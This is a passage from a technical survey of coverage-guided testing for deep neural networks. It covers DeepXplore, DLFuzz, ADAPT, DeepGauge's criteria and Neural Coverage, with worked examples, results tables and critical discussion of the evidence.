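The adjustment in step 2 depends on the kind of data. For images, the simplest rule imitates a change in lighting by changing every pixel by the same amount, up if the average of the gradient is positive and down if it is negative. A second rule places a single small rectangle over part of the image, and a third scatters tiny black patches across it, like dirt on a lens. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, but it may not delete entries or change the code, so the altered app should still do everything it did before.

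These rules let DeepXplore make much larger changes than an adversarial attack can, because an image remains recognisable when the whole scene gets darker. The paper's second page shows a driving network that correctly steers left on one image of a road but steers right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The small network fails in a similar way, since darkening a by 0.02 gives (0.88, 0.18), the class B point that FGSM found.

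The rules also limit which neurons a seed can activate. Changing the lighting preserves the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so brightening or darkening seed a cannot activate $h_2$. DeepXplore would need a different seed, such as c, to cover that neuron.

### Results on 15 networks

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks with 132,057 neurons in total, three networks for each of five datasets. For each network they drew 2,000 random seeds from the dataset's test set. All the image experiments summarised here used only the lighting rule.

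| Dataset | Task | Disagreements found for the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Udacity | Steering a car | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Contagio/VirusTotal | Malicious PDF files | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Drebin | Malicious Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

DeepXplore usually found a disagreement in about a second on a laptop, although the first one between the Android detectors took roughly 6 to 8 seconds. These numbers are high, since DeepXplore saves only one test each time it visits a seed. Nearly every ImageNet and Drebin seed led to a disagreement.

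Whether a disagreement reveals which model is wrong depends on the data. In the evaluation, DeepXplore took a PDF known to be malware and raised its size feature from 1 to 34, its count of actions from 0 to 21 and its count of object endings from 1 to 20. A detector then classified the file as benign, which was wrong because none of those changes makes it harmless. For an unlabelled photograph, a disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, but not which one, as long as the altered image still has a clear correct answer.

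Using a number of inputs equal to 1% of each test set, DeepXplore also covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial inputs. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The result mainly shows that the search works as intended, because neither alternative is designed to raise coverage.

DeepXplore could also reach 100% coverage from only 6 to 35 seeds, depending on the dataset, in 6.6 to 196.4 seconds. However, in the image and driving networks, some neurons were very hard to activate in the fully connected layers, where each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Pei and colleagues therefore left fully connected layers out of the count, so the 100% figure excludes some of the neurons that are hardest to activate.

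DeepXplore then added 100 of its tests to the 60,000 MNIST training images and trained three networks, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, for five more epochs. The new images had no labels, so each got the class that most of the networks chose. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with 100 random or 100 adversarial images.

The upper end of that range is hard to interpret, because LeNet-1, the weakest of the three networks, already scored 98.33% in the main evaluation and could not have gained 3 percentage points on the same test set. Either the networks in this experiment started from a lower accuracy, or part of the difference comes from the comparison networks doing worse. The labels are also a weakness. They come from a majority vote, so any mistake that most of the networks share enters the training data.

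In a last experiment, Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to find mislabelled training data. They trained one LeNet-5 on correct MNIST labels and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. DeepXplore then generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. By searching the training set for the images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. But the method needs a network trained on clean labels, and a developer with a clean copy of the same data could just compare the labels.

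### Does coverage make the tests more varied?

Pei and colleagues included coverage in the objective because they expected it to lead the search to different kinds of error. To test this, they ran DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST seeds with $\lambda_2$ at 0, which switches the coverage term off, and again with $\lambda_2$ at 1. They ran this comparison three times, with a threshold of 0.25.

| Run | Diversity, without and with the coverage term | Neuron coverage | Disagreements |
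|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

Diversity rose by 19%, 30% and 7%, and the number of disagreements fell by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues accept fewer disagreements in order to find different errors. They argue, reasonably, that the number of disagreements is a poor measure by itself.

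DeepXplore's diversity score is the average $L_1$ distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels) between each generated image and its seed. It measures how far the search moved each image, but not how much the tests differ from one another. A hundred images that all fail in the same way would score as highly diverse if DeepXplore had brightened each of them a lot.

The lighting rule makes this worse because it changes every pixel by the same amount. A larger $L_1$ distance from the seed can then only mean that DeepXplore brightened or darkened the image more. The coverage term probably pulls the search away from the shortest route to a disagreement, so the image has changed more by the time the models disagree. Another experiment is consistent with this: on all five datasets, the first disagreement took longer to find when $\lambda_2$ was 3 than when it was 0.5.

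There were also only three runs. Without the coverage term, diversity ranged from 170.8 to 237.9 across them. That spread of 67 is larger than the biggest increase from adding the term, which was 59.

Counting the distinct wrong classes, or measuring distances between the tests, would have been a better check on variety. The experiment gives little reason to believe that raising neuron coverage uncovers different faults, and later tests of coverage as a goal were even less favourable. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, found that pursuing coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs.

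### When the models agree

DeepXplore needs at least two models for the same task that differ enough for a search to find inputs on which they disagree. Suppose a second network is identical to the small example network except that its weight on $h_3$ is 12 instead of 10. Darkening $a$ by $\delta$ keeps $h_1$ at 0.7 and lowers $h_3$ to $0.1 - 2\delta$. The original network changes from class A to class B at $\delta = 0.015$, and the second changes at about 0.021. The two networks disagree between those values, and a search with small enough steps will find an input in that range.

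If the second network's weight is 10.1, the two networks change class at almost the same point. They disagree only in an interval about 0.0003 wide, which a longer step can skip over.

Pei and colleagues measured how similar two networks have to be before DeepXplore fails to find a disagreement. They compared one LeNet-1 with variants of it, using 100 seeds per comparison and stopping after 1,000 steps. When the variant had one more or one fewer filter per layer (a filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image), DeepXplore took 69.6 steps on average to find the first disagreement. With a difference of four filters per layer, it took 18.7. When the networks' training sets differed by 10,000 images, it took 256.9 steps, and when they differed by 100 images, it took 616.1. When they differed by a single image, it reached the step limit without finding a disagreement.

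Pei and colleagues regard this as a good result, because independently built networks differ by far more. But a developer who has retrained a network on slightly different data and wants to know what changed may find the two versions too alike for DeepXplore to tell apart.

Shared mistakes are the more serious limit. If $\delta$ is 0.03, both of the small networks above put the darkened input in class B. If its correct class is still A, both networks are wrong, and DeepXplore saves nothing. Pei and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because developers usually build and train their networks independently. But their own MNIST networks all learned from the same 60,000 images. If those images contain no examples of some way of writing a 7, all three networks may well misread it in the same way.

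### DLFuzz: comparing a model with itself

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for a second model. It changes an image very slightly and compares the network's answers before and after. Like adversarial attacks, it assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the correct answer, so if the two answers differ, at least one must be wrong. As with DeepXplore, the seed images don't need labels.

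With only one network there is no disagreement between models to maximise, so DLFuzz pushes the image towards the network's next-best guesses. Its objective is

$$\mathrm{obj} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i.$$

Here $c$ is the network's confidence in its original answer, the $c_i$ are its confidences in the $k$ next most likely classes, and the $n_i$ are the activations of $m$ chosen neurons. By default $k$ is 4 and $m$ is 10. Suppose the network's confidence is 0.70 in its original answer and 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 in the next four classes. Without the neuron term, the objective is 0.29 − 0.70 = −0.41. If a change to the image lowers the confidence in the original answer to 0.40 and changes the other four to 0.42, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.02, the objective rises to 0.18 and the network's answer changes.

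Like a coverage-guided fuzzer, DLFuzz keeps a changed image as a new seed if it raises neuron coverage enough and stays close to the original. The required rise falls over time because new neurons become harder to cover. Reusing changed images lets DLFuzz find many failures from one original image, whereas DeepXplore moves on to another seed after finding one failure.

One of four strategies selects the $m$ neurons: those that past tests activated most often, those they activated rarely, those with the largest weights, or those closest to the activation threshold. Guo and colleagues base the first strategy on ordinary software, where experience suggests that code which runs very often or very rarely is more likely to contain defects. They hope that exciting frequently activated neurons will activate others and so raise coverage. In their trials on two networks, all four strategies raised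 coverage more than DeepXplore did and performed about equally well, with the first slightly ahead.

Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on the six MNIST and ImageNet networks used in the DeepXplore paper, with 20 random images for each network. On average, DLFuzz reached 2.86% higher neuron coverage and generated 338.59% more adversarial inputs, with changes that were 89.82% smaller. It also took 20.11% less time per adversarial input on average. On ResNet50, the largest network, DLFuzz was about 59% slower than DeepXplore because it had to choose among 94,056 neurons.

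The gain in coverage is small, and the two larger figures are due in large part to how the tools work. On MNIST, DeepXplore produced 20 inputs from 20 images, the most it can produce in one pass through the seeds. DLFuzz produced 47 for one of those networks because it keeps going after the first failure. DLFuzz also has to keep its changes small because it compares each result only with the same network's earlier answer, while DeepXplore can make a visible change of lighting because it checks each result against other models.

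The network's earlier answer is a weaker oracle than a second model in one respect. If the network misclassifies an image and repeats the mistake after every small change, DLFuzz reports no error, whereas an independent model might have given a different answer. DLFuzz's tests also stay close to existing images, like those of an adversarial attack. Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 adversarial inputs and found none whose subject had changed, which supports the assumption that the images keep their identity.

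They also retrained three MNIST networks with 114 of the new images and reported accuracy gains of up to 1.8%. Like DeepXplore's figure, this is more than the networks had room to improve, since even the weakest of the three misclassified only 1.67% of the test set in the DeepXplore paper.

### ADAPT: learning which neurons to target

DeepXplore targets neurons that have never been active, and DLFuzz by default targets those active most often. Both rules are guesses, and Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, found that no fixed rule worked well on every network. DLFuzz sometimes did worse than picking neurons at random. Their tool, ADAPT, learns a selection rule during testing.

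ADAPT describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features. Seventeen of them never change, such as which quarter of the network the neuron is in, what type of layer it belongs to and how large its weights are. The other 12 change as testing goes on and record, for instance, whether the neuron has ever been active and how often. A strategy $p$ is a list of 29 numbers between −1 and 1, one for each feature. The score of a neuron $n$ is the sum of the numbers for the features it has:

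$$\mathrm{score}_p(n) = F(n) \cdot p.$$

If a strategy gives 0.6 to neurons in the last quarter of the layers and −0.2 to neurons with weights in the top 10%, a neuron with only these two features scores 0.4. ADAPT picks the ten highest-scoring neurons and changes the image to increase their combined value.

For this purpose Lee and colleagues define a neuron's value as its weighted sum before the activation function, which avoids the zero gradient of an inactive ReLU neuron. At b in the small network, the sum for $h_3$ is −0.3 with a gradient of (1, 1), so the search raises both inputs. Inactive neurons in earlier layers can still block the gradient. Unlike the other two tools, ADAPT has no term that rewards wrong answers, so any failures it finds are a by-product of the search for coverage.

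It begins with 100 random strategies, tries each one and records which neurons it covered. From the latest 300 records, it fills a pool of 50 possible parents. It first adds the smallest group of strategies that together cover as many neurons as possible, then fills the remaining places with the strategies that individually covered the most. Suppose the pool has three places. Strategy P covers neurons 1 to 4, Q covers 5 and 6, and no strategy covers any others. P and Q each get a place, and P also gets the third because it covers the most, which makes it more likely to become a parent.

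To make a new strategy, ADAPT draws two parents at random, takes each of the 29 numbers from one or the other, and adds a little random noise. It makes 100 new strategies this way and repeats the process until time runs out.

Lee and colleagues tested four networks, allowing 10 minutes for each MNIST image and an hour for each ImageNet image. They ran every tool with two coverage measures, neuron coverage and a variant that counts the most active neurons in each layer. ADAPT reached the highest coverage every time. On VGG-19, an ImageNet network with 16,168 neurons, it reached 67.8% neuron coverage, compared with 49.5% for the next best method.

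The table shows the failures on two of the networks when neuron coverage was the goal. The third column is the average number of adversarial inputs per seed image. "Wrong labels" counts each wrong class once per seed image, so it is a rough measure of variety. DLFuzz appears twice, once with its default strategy and once with three strategies in rotation.

| Network | Method | Adversarial inputs per seed | Wrong labels | Seeds with a failure |
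|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | ADAPT | 3,974.5 | 109 | 20 of 20 |
| LeNet-5 | Random neurons | 225.3 | 39 | 17 of 20 |
| LeNet-5 | DeepXplore | 39.0 | 37 | 17 of 20 |
| LeNet-5 | DLFuzz, default | 2.0 | 4 | 4 of 20 |
| LeNet-5 | DLFuzz, rotating | 183.8 | 45 | 18 of 20 |
| VGG-19 | ADAPT | 5,301.0 | 265 | 10 of 10 |
| VGG-19 | Random neurons | 1,135.0 | 56 | 6 of 10 |
| VGG-19 | DeepXplore | 695.4 | 25 | 5 of 10 |
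| VGG-19 | DLFuzz, default | 4,713.2 | 9 | 8 of 10 |
| VGG-19 | DLFuzz, rotating | 2,131.0 | 100 | 9 of 10 |

DLFuzz's default strategy shows why a raw count of failures is misleading. On VGG-19, it found almost as many adversarial inputs as ADAPT, but its inputs covered only 9 wrong labels, while ADAPT's covered 265. Lee and colleagues explain that the most active neurons soon stop changing, so the tool keeps pushing images in the same direction and produces many near-copies.

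Lee and colleagues ran DeepXplore with a single network and labelled images, so in effect they tested only its rule for choosing neurons, without the comparison between models that the original tool uses as its oracle. When neuron coverage was the goal, choosing neurons at random found at least as many wrong labels on all four networks as DeepXplore's rule of choosing inactive ones.

The strategies that ADAPT learned also suggest that a rule for choosing neurons worked out on one network can be wrong for another. On VGG-19, "never activated" was among the three features that counted most against a neuron, which is the opposite of DeepXplore's rule. On the two MNIST networks, frequent activation counted against a neuron, contrary to DLFuzz's default. Neurons in the last quarter of the layers were good targets in three of the networks but bad ones in VGG-19, where that quarter includes fully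 connected layers.

Lee and colleagues also report that coverage is highly correlated with the variety of wrong labels, but only weakly with the number of adversarial inputs. On VGG-19, ranking the methods by neuron coverage gives the same order as ranking them by wrong labels. This is better evidence for coverage than DeepXplore's distances from the seed, because it measures different wrong answers. The evidence is still weak, because Lee and colleagues judged the correlation from their charts and tables without calculating it, and compared only six methods. A method that changes images in more varied ways could also easily raise both coverage and the number of different wrong labels, without the first causing the second.

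## Coverage measured on single neurons and whole layers

Neuron coverage treats every activation above the threshold alike. In the small network, a suite gets the same credit for $h_1$ whether the neuron's highest activation is 0.01 or 0.9. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed five more detailed measures. Some record how much of a neuron's normal range the tests have covered and whether any test has gone beyond it. The others record which neurons are the most active in their layer.

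### Ranges from the training data

DeepGauge finds a neuron's normal range by running the trained network on all the training inputs and recording the neuron's lowest and highest activations, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. Ma and colleagues call the interval between these values the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region. They want tests to cover both regions because errors can occur in either.

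Each neuron therefore has its own scale, whereas neuron coverage applies one threshold to neurons that may behave very differently. The ranges also stay fixed during testing, unlike DeepXplore's rescaling, which changes with every input.

Ma and colleagues used the range because they considered the full statistical distribution of each neuron's activations, which they would have preferred, too computationally demanding for large networks. Only two training inputs determine a neuron's range, so a single unusual image can widen it. Values near the ends of the range count as part of the major function region even if they are very rare in the training data.

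### The five criteria on the small network

*k-multisection neuron coverage* (KMNC) divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections, $S_1^n$ to $S_k^n$, and measures the share of sections that at least one test reaches:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S_i^n : \exists\, x \in T,\; \mathrm{out}(n,x) \in S_i^n\}|}{k \times |N|}.$$

*Neuron boundary coverage* (NBC) looks outside the range. Let $U$ be the set of neurons that some test pushes above $\mathrm{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some test pushes below $\mathrm{low}_n$. *Strong neuron activation coverage* (SNAC) uses only the upper side:

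$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2 \times |N|}, \qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}.$$

Suppose all three hidden neurons of the small network have the range [0, 0.8] on the training data, and $k$ is 4. Each section is then 0.2 wide.

| Neuron | a | b | c | Sections that a, b and c reach | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.9 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1, 4 | 0 |
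| $h_3$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The suite {a, b, c} has full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, but its multisection coverage is only 6/12 and its boundary coverage is 0/6. The table also shows that no test takes $h_3$ above 0.1, so the suite contains no input with a large sum. The input (0.8, 0.7) would give $h_3$ an activation of 0.5, and adding it would raise multisection coverage to 7/12.

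Adding d instead takes $h_1$ to 0.9, above its range. Boundary coverage rises to 1/6 and strong activation coverage to 1/3, while multisection coverage stays at 6/12, because the values of the other two neurons fall into sections the suite has already reached.

Boundary coverage cannot exceed 3/6 in this network, because all three ranges start at 0 and ReLU never outputs a negative value. Ma and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their experiments. Strong activation coverage was usually higher than boundary coverage, and they suggest that ReLU makes the lower regions harder to reach.

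The other two criteria compare neurons within a layer. *Top-k neuron coverage* (TKNC) is the share of neurons that have been among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test:

$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T,k) = \frac{\big|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{i} \mathrm{top}_k(x,i)\big|}{|N|},$$

where $\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)$ is the set of the $k$ most active neurons in layer $i$. With $k = 1$, $h_1$ is the most active hidden neuron for a, b and d, and $h_2$ is the most active for c, so all four inputs together cover 2/3. *Top-k neuron patterns* (TKNP) counts the different combinations of top neurons across all layers. The small network has one hidden layer, so the four inputs produce two patterns, $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$. A second hidden layer of three neurons would raise the number of possible patterns from three to nine.

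Ties cause difficulty in ReLU networks, where many activations are exactly zero. For input b with $k = 2$, $h_1$ ranks first and the other two neurons tie at 0, so the formula does not determine which of them is in the top two. *DeepGini* (2019) restates the rule so that a neuron counts if its output is at least the $k$th highest value in its layer. Input b then covers all three neurons, although two of them are inactive.

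### The experiments with adversarial inputs

Ma and colleagues tested the criteria on LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 for MNIST digits, and on VGG-19 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet photographs. They first measured the coverage of 10,000 ordinary test images for MNIST and 5,000 for ImageNet. For each attack, they then added an equal number of adversarial images to the ordinary ones and measured coverage again. They could not run JSMA on the two ImageNet networks. The table gives the results for three of the five networks, with 10,000 sections per neuron for KMNC.

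| Network | Criterion | Ordinary images | + FGSM | + BIM | + JSMA | + Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | KMNC | 39.7% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| LeNet-4 | NBC | 9.1% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| LeNet-4 | SNAC | 13.5% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| VGG-19 | KMNC | 13.5% | 18.8% | 19.1% | – | 18.5% |
| VGG-19 | NBC | 2.8% | 8.7% | 7.4% | – | 2.9% |
| VGG-19 | SNAC | 4.6% | 10.5% | 9.8% | – | 4.7% |
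| ResNet-50 | KMNC | 22.8% | 29.3% | 29.6% | – | 29.4% |
| ResNet-50 | NBC | 4.1% | 6.9% | 11.5% | – | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50 | SNAC | 4.7% | 7.0% | 13.1% | – | 5.4% |

In LeNet-4, the JSMA images raised multisection coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% and roughly doubled strong activation coverage. The ordinary images pushed 20 of the network's 148 neurons above their training maximum, and the JSMA images raised that number to 41.

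The largest rise that Ma and colleagues single out is on ResNet-50, where the BIM images raised boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5%. They call this an increase of 280%, but it is about 180%, since 11.5 is 280% of 4.1. They make the same mistake for strong activation coverage, giving 279% for a rise from 4.7% to 13.1%.

The top-k measures were less informative. Top-1 neuron coverage on LeNet-4 rose from 62.2% to at most 66.2%. On the two ImageNet networks, the ordinary images produced 4,999 top-1 patterns, so almost every image had its own pattern and the count just measured the number of images. With twice as many images, ResNet-50 had almost twice as many patterns.

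Ma and colleagues also measured DeepXplore's neuron coverage on the same sets, at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. It hardly changed when they added the adversarial images. They conclude that their criteria detect differences that neuron coverage misses, and that a suite with higher coverage may have a better chance of finding defects. They caution that, as in ordinary software, raising coverage does not necessarily expose new defects.

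### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

The experiment has no control group. None of the five measures can fall when a tester adds inputs, and each adversarial set doubled the size of the suite. Adding another 10,000 ordinary digits instead would also have raised multisection coverage, perhaps by as much.

Suite size alone can have a large effect on coverage. If 10,000 inputs fell uniformly at random across a neuron's 10,000 sections, they would reach about $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%, of them. Another 10,000 such inputs would bring this to $1 - e^{-2}$, or 86%. Real activations bunch together, so the true figures would be lower, but the rise in the example is unrelated to errors. Size limited the ImageNet suites even more. A test can reach only one section per neuron, which is why, as *DeepGini* points out, almost all single tests have the same multisection coverage. The 5,000 ordinary photographs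 could therefore cover at most half of a neuron's 10,000 sections, and adding 5,000 more images removed that limit.

The boundary measures don't depend on suite size in this way, but they may reflect how far an image departs from normal rather than whether the network gets it wrong. On all five networks, the Carlini-Wagner images raised boundary coverage and strong activation coverage the least or tied for the least among the attacks. In LeNet-4 they pushed no additional neuron above its training maximum. Yet in Carlini and Wagner's own tests, the attack succeeded on every image. Ma and colleagues explain that the attack makes smaller changes to images, which disturb the network's internal values less.

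The small network also shows that coverage does not depend on whether a test exposes a failure. The adversarial point (0.88, 0.18) gives activations of 0.7, 0 and 0.06, which fall in the same sections as those of a. Adding this point to the suite {a, b, c} exposes a failure but leaves all five measures unchanged. Adding d raises two of the measures whether or not the network's answer for d is right.

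In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) applied Carlini-Wagner perturbations to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images without changing the network's answers. Boundary coverage rose by 3.33 percentage points on ResNet50, 2.06 on VGG16 and 1.12 on MobileNet-V2. The full set of 10,000 unaltered test images had raised it by 0.27 points at most. PGD perturbations that also left the answers unchanged did not raise coverage, so the effect depends on the attack.

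An activation outside the range seen in the training data can also be a sign that the input no longer makes sense. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) trained a second network to estimate how likely an image is to belong with the training data, and treated unlikely images as invalid. By this standard, an average of 42% of the tests from three generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, were invalid. For LeNet-1, the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore had a neuron coverage of 69.2%, and adding the first 100 invalid ones raised it to 80.8%. They also report that KMNC, NBC and SNAC cannot distinguish valid tests from invalid ones. A tester who tries to increase such a measure may therefore collect images that have no correct answer.

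*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later study of language models, supplied the missing control. Its co-authors include Lei Ma, the first author of *DeepGauge*. The study compared the coverage that erroneous inputs add with the coverage that merely noisy inputs add, and found a difference of only 0.32%. Ren, Song and colleagues infer that erroneous inputs raise coverage largely because they are new to the network. The criteria were better at measuring the diversity of the inputs, which they tracked in 26 of 33 configurations.

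### Neural Coverage: measuring a layer's spread

Yuan and colleagues also designed a replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC), and presented it at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in 2023. They object that the earlier criteria divide continuous activations into sections or on-off states, and that they examine neurons one at a time even though the neurons of a layer work together.

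Suppose one suite of two tests drives a pair of neurons to (0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.7), and another drives the same pair to (0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.1). Each neuron takes the same two values in both suites, so KMNC, NBC and SNAC give the suites equal scores, even though the neurons rise together in the first suite and move in opposite directions in the second.

NLC instead starts from the covariance of every pair of neurons in a layer, computed over the whole suite:

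$$\varsigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(n_i - \mathbb{E}[n_i])(n_j - \mathbb{E}[n_j])\big].$$

This is positive if the two activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its activations spread. All these values form the layer's covariance matrix. The score adds up their absolute values, divides by the size of the matrix and sums over the layers:

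$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\varsigma_{ij}^{\,l}|,$$

where $m_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$. For the hidden layer of the small network and the suite {a, b, c}, the matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.087 & -0.093 & -0.003 \\ -0.093 & 0.109 & 0.008 \\ -0.003 & 0.008 & 0.002 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The large negative entry arises because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never active together. Before rounding, the nine absolute values add up to 0.407, so the layer's score is 0.407 / 9 = 0.0452.

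Yuan and colleagues derived this design from eight requirements for a coverage criterion. It should:

1. describe a neuron's continuous output precisely;
2. take account of correlations between neurons;
3. analyse how the outputs of a layer are distributed;
4. respond to the density of that distribution, so that an input in a sparsely populated region counts;
5. be able to use what the training data shows about the network;
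6. run as matrix operations, which graphics processors handle quickly;
7. allow a cheap update when a new test arrives;
8. have no settings for the user to choose.

To illustrate the fourth requirement, they add a few outlying points to a cloud of activations while staying within both neurons' existing ranges. NBC and SNAC do not change, while the sum of the absolute covariances rises from 13.2 to 13.4. They include the last requirement because, in their trials, the results of earlier criteria ranged from almost zero to saturation depending on the choice of $k$ or the threshold. They designed NLC as well as the list of requirements, so it is unsurprising that NLC was the only one of the 13 criteria they rated to meet all eight.

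### How NLC performed

Yuan and colleagues tested whether coverage criteria score a varied test suite above a repetitive one. They compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with two suites made of noisy copies of only 100 of those images, one with 10,000 copies and the other with 100,000. They argued that a sound criterion should rank the real test set first and the smaller set of copies last. The table gives the rise in each measure over the training data on ResNet50.

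| Criterion | Real test set | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, $k = 100$ | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| NBC | 0% | 4.85% | 1.75% |
| SNAC | 0% | 2.62% | 0.97% |
| TKNC, $k = 10$ | 0.38% | 0.68% | 0.36% |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC produced the expected order. It did so on two other image networks and on all three networks for ImageNet. The earlier criteria mostly favoured the largest suite.

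NLC also rose more for adversarial examples than for ordinary test images. On ResNet50 it rose by 1.0 for the test set, 2.4 for Carlini-Wagner examples and 22.9 for PGD examples. For the 1,000 perturbed images that left the network's answers unchanged, it rose by only 0.13 to 0.20, whereas NBC had scored the Carlini-Wagner ones above the test set.

The most practical result comes from using each measure in turn to guide fuzzing. Each run had 1,000 seeds and ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, fuzzing with NLC kept 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 8,716. Random alteration with no coverage check produced 4,730 errors in 10,000 images. Neuron coverage led to 1,063 errors, SNAC to 5, and KMNC to none because the fuzzer kept no images. On ImageNet, the errors found with NLC fell into 732 wrong classes, compared with 595 for random alteration.

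Yuan and colleagues say the range-based criteria did poorly because modern networks normalise their activations, so a random alteration seldom moves a neuron's activation to a value not yet covered. The zero for KMNC is still hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which noisy copies of 100 images raised the same measure, with the same $k$, by about 27 percentage points. But NLC's advantage over random alteration doesn't depend on the KMNC result, and it is the best evidence that NLC is useful.

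### Whether NLC is a coverage criterion

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, also at ICSE, argue that NLC lacks three properties that any coverage criterion needs. Two of the five critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier devised surprise adequacy, a rival measure of how much an input differs from the training data. The NLC paper had rated the coverage criteria built on surprise adequacy below its own. However, the critics' objections are mostly arithmetic, so anyone can check them.

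**Monotonicity** means that adding tests never lowers coverage: if suite $X$ is part of suite $Y$, then $f(X) \leq f(Y)$. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Two more tests, with activations of +5 and −5, bring it down to

$$\frac{100 + 100 + 25 + 25}{4} = 62.5.$$

The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one but gets a lower score. The same thing happens in the small network, where adding d to {a, b, c} lowers the hidden layer's score from 0.0452 to 0.0444, even though d takes $h_1$ to a value that no other test reaches.

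Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so NLC accepts an update only if it raises the score. This rule makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with ±10 come first, the variance is 100 and NLC discards the tests with ±5, so the score stays at 100. If the tests with ±5 come first, the variance starts at 25, the tests with ±10 raise it to 62.5, and all four tests count.

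Kim and colleagues measured the effect of input order by shuffling the test sets 20 times and recomputing NLC for three networks. The gap between the highest and lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. These differences are too small to overturn the comparison with noisy copies, where the real test set scored at least twice as high as either alternative, but they could easily mislead a developer checking whether 50 new tests have improved a suite. Ren and colleagues likewise found that a version of NLC varied with input order on language models.

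**Boundedness** means the measure has a known maximum, so a tester can express progress as a percentage and set a target. NLC can grow without limit and its scale changes from network to network, so its value doesn't show how much testing remains. The CIFAR-10 test set raised it by 1.03 on ResNet50, 403.95 on VGG16 and 0.61 on MobileNet-V2.

Yuan and colleagues had defended NLC's lack of a maximum before the critique appeared. They argue that a DNN has no equivalent of a program's last unexecuted line, and that reaching 100% on an older criterion means little. The CIFAR-10 training images alone bring ResNet to 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2, after which the measure can't guide further tests. They advise developers to raise NLC as high as they can, and they treat a variance that has stopped rising as a sign that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour.

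A maximum is not enough by itself. Boundary coverage has a maximum, but the small network can never get past half of it. Kim and colleagues concede that full coverage is impractical in ordinary software too. Monotonicity and order independence are harder to give up, because without them the score may change even when what the tests have exercised has not. DeepGauge's criteria have both properties, since they count regions or patterns that stay covered once a test has reached them. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure could also have both, perhaps by measuring the volume of activation space that the tests span, though this might take a lot of computation.

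They also doubt that NLC captures the structure of a layer. These two covariance matrices have the same sum of absolute values, 16:

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In $\Sigma_1$ the middle neuron varies with both of the others, while in $\Sigma_2$ it varies with neither, but NLC gives both matrices the same value. NLC also cannot distinguish the two suites used to show why correlations matter, because their covariances are +0.09 and −0.09 and NLC takes the absolute value.

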